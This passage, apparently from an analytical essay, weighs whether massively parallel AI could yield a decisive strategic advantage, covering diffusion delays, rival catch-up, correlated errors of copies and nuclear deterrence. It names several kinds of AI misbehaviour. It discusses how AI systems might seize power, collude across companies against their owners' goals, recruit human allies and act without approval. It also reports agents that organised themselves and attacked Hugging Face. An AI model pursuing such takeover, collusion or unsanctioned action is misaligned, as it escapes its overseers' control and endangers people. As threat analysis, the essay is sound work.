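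Sable avoids this difficulty because its parts share memories, an advantage that Bostrom expects only some designs to have. Current agents must instead send messages or write notes. They can easily collect the results of separable work this way, but the premise is much weaker for strategy, which often involves choices that depend on each other.

### Acting before others can respond

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained under human control. The paper distinguishes invention, innovation and diffusion, which a review in Jotwell illustrates with legal research. Creating a new language model is invention, building a research tool with it is innovation, and widespread adoption of the tool by law firms is diffusion. Diffusion depends on people and institutions, so it can take much longer than invention.

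They also reject the assumption that a more capable model automatically gives someone more power. *Existential and/or Normal Technology* identifies this as their main disagreement with people who expect superintelligence. Narayanan's slides for *AI as Normal Technology* point to a large gap between models and useful products. A thousand good plans give their owner little power until there are budgets, permits and people willing to carry them out.

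Physical work adds further delay. Suppose a new weapon normally takes 12 months to design and 24 to build and test. If AI reduces the design time to a week, the total falls from 36 months to just over 24, and rivals still have two years to notice the factories. Adding more lines of reasoning can save no more than the 12 months of design. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* points out that the weapon may also fail in the field or fit poorly with existing forces.

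*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (Forethought, 2025) argues that progress will nevertheless be extremely fast. It estimates that AI labour is growing about 25-fold a year, because the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold while the supply of chips grows 2.5-fold. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. If AI and human researchers were contributing equally, a year of such growth would raise their combined effort 13-fold. The paper concludes that a century of technological progress could happen in less than ten years, followed by rapid industrial growth.

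At $\lambda = 0.5$, a 13-fold increase in effort would make research only 3.6 times as fast, though continued growth in effort would soon raise that figure. Forethought expects mathematics, computer science and computational biology to advance much faster than particle physics or drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive. This partly agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor, since both views hold that physical constraints will limit the pace of progress in some fields.

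Slow institutions can also help an attacker by delaying the defenders' response. Forethought imagines the last century's events happening ten times as fast, so that the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought that a decision within 24 hours would have been very different and much riskier. If technology speeds up and people don't, governments may have to act on a new threat before they have time to understand it. A human owner who wants to approve an AI's plans faces the same time pressure, but an AI system that acts without approval does not.

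*AI is not normal technology* argues, in reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, that AI's effects may be gradual at first even if AI is unlike earlier technologies. The point is logically sound, but anyone who claims that AI will bring sudden power still has to explain how results would get past the slow steps. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, likewise criticise forecasts in which AI simply dissolves human institutions.

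The premise is most plausible when a result takes effect through software. Even then, defenders installed the PHP fix on many servers within hours. Actions that require factories, soldiers or public consent give rivals much more time to respond.

### Rivals with the same breadth

Breadth from running many instances is unusually easy to copy. A rival needs chips and access to a good enough model, and may be able to rent both. It may also benefit from leaked secrets. A human organisation with 10,000 experts takes decades to build, but a company that already has the chips can start 10,000 more instances of a model almost immediately.

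Forethought's growth rates give an idea of what a lead in time would be worth. If a rival is three to nine months behind in everything, the leader has

$$25^{0.25} \approx 2.2 \quad\text{to}\quad 25^{0.75} \approx 11$$

times as much AI labour. If the rival has just as many chips and lags only in software, the yearly factor is 10 instead of 25, and the leader's advantage is 1.8 to 5.6 times. At $\lambda = 0.5$, that makes the leader about 1.3 to 2.4 times as fast. Such a lead could win many contests, but it hardly amounts to world domination.

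The gap could grow if AI research accelerates itself, as in AI 2027, so the returns to extra researchers are central to this premise too. Grace gives a reason why rivals may not fall far behind at first. Until an AI system contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does, most of its progress comes from the outside world, which must therefore also be advancing quickly.

A leader could try to keep its advantage by interfering with other projects, as Sable does, but rivals could also interfere with the leader's. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* describes an argument that countries fearing such an advantage would strike the leading project first, with cyberattacks or physical force. AI development is currently vulnerable to both. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, thezvi also expects countries to consider preventive action, including war, if they think waiting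 will leave them powerless. A visible lead may therefore be hard to keep, although these threats work only if rivals notice the lead in time.

### Copies that make the same mistake

Bostrom counts copying as an advantage partly because copies could have the same goals. But copies probably also share blind spots, so many copies attempting the same problem would be less useful than the same number of independent reasoners.

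Shared errors do less harm than independent ones to a plan in which every part must work. If a plan has 20 parts, each with an independent 95% chance of success, the whole plan succeeds only about 36% of the time. If the parts always succeed or fail together, it succeeds 95% of the time. Identical copies of an AI system might therefore be good at carrying out a complicated plan but bad at noticing that it rests on a false assumption.

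An opponent could also exploit a weakness the copies share, by finding an input that misleads one and trying it on the rest. This is less likely to work on a human organisation, whose members are less alike. The owner can reduce this risk by mixing different models, as Pavlova and Tanaka did in their guessing game, or by having people check the crucial assumptions. But mixing models may make the copies' goals less alike, which matters more if the AI is acting for itself.

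### Nuclear retaliation

A state with a large lead in AI still has to consider its rivals' nuclear weapons. Deterrence rests on the belief that a country could survive a first strike and retaliate with unacceptable force. According to *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, an attacker could overcome this deterrent by preventing the other side's leaders from ordering retaliation, destroying the weapons they would use, or protecting itself well enough that retaliation did little harm.

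Near-certainty about each weapon may not be enough. Imagine that a country has ten missile submarines at sea and that an attacker has a 95% chance of disabling each one, independently. The chance of disabling all ten is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 60\%.$$

To have a 99% chance of destroying all ten submarines, the attacker would need a chance of about 99.9% for each one. AI could analyse information about all ten at once, but more analysis does not help if the sensors have not detected a submarine. The attacker also cannot rehearse against the real force, and one surviving submarine could destroy several cities.

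Experts disagree about how secure deterrence will remain. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers, considers whether artificial general intelligence would fundamentally change the nuclear balance or mainly spread destructive capabilities to more people. Spreading them would be dangerous but would make it harder for one country to dominate. In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, Zweibelson (2026) expects AI that exceeds people in ability, scale and scope to disrupt strategic thought completely within a decade. thezvi thinks sufficiently strong AI could presumably overturn nuclear deterrence.

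These are forecasts, and much depends on what "sufficiently strong" means. An AI system might find a new method of detection or defence, but that would come from the quality of its reasoning or from one lucky line of reasoning among many. Breadth alone gives no particular reason to expect such a discovery. A state could also gain a great deal of influence through trade and technology without ever testing its rivals' deterrent, although those rivals could still resist conquest.

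### Whose advantage?

The argument applies differently to a state, a company and an AI system acting for itself. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* treats decisive strategic advantage as a national goal that the United States might pursue using an AI system. A state already has an army, factories and legal authority, so it can act on many results at once. But its leaders may be too cautious to gamble on domination, or unable to agree on how to use their lead.

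A company may have better models than its government but usually lacks the means to defend its data centres. If its lead became threatening, the government could take control of the company, as Christiano suggested. The company would probably have to hide its strength or obtain the government's support, in which case the advantage would belong at least partly to the state.

An AI system would start with none of these things and would have to rely on chips someone else owns. These things would be easier to get if people gave AI systems control of businesses, robots and weapons, as Karnofsky expects them to. One of Grace's readers compared the problem to the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, in which a few hundred men defeated societies of millions. Others objected that the Spanish had help from disease and many local allies. Kokotajlo, who later worked on AI 2027, replied that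 an AI system could find allies too, perhaps by advising one side in a war between people.

Competition between owners offers less protection against AI systems than it does against a single state or company. If ten companies have equally capable AIs, no company can easily dominate the others. But Karnofsky points out that this balance fails if the AIs cooperate across companies toward a goal their owners don't share. The relevant comparison is then between the combined strength of all the AIs and that of people.

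Agents do not always keep to the roles their owners intend. CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"* reports that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that organised themselves in July 2026 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. An owner that adds agents to gain an advantage may therefore also be enlarging a group it does not fully control.

Deterrence also changes, because an AI system has no cities or population of its own to protect, and threats against ours may not restrain it. It does need electricity, chips and people or robots to maintain them, and a nuclear war could destroy all of these. Sable keeps some people alive to do this maintenance until robots can replace them. An AI system that still depended on human industry would have a strong reason to avoid such a war, but might be more willing than a government to risk one. Another of Grace's readers suggested that the United States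 would probably have refused an even chance of world domination or destruction, but that an AI without ordinary human caution might accept it.
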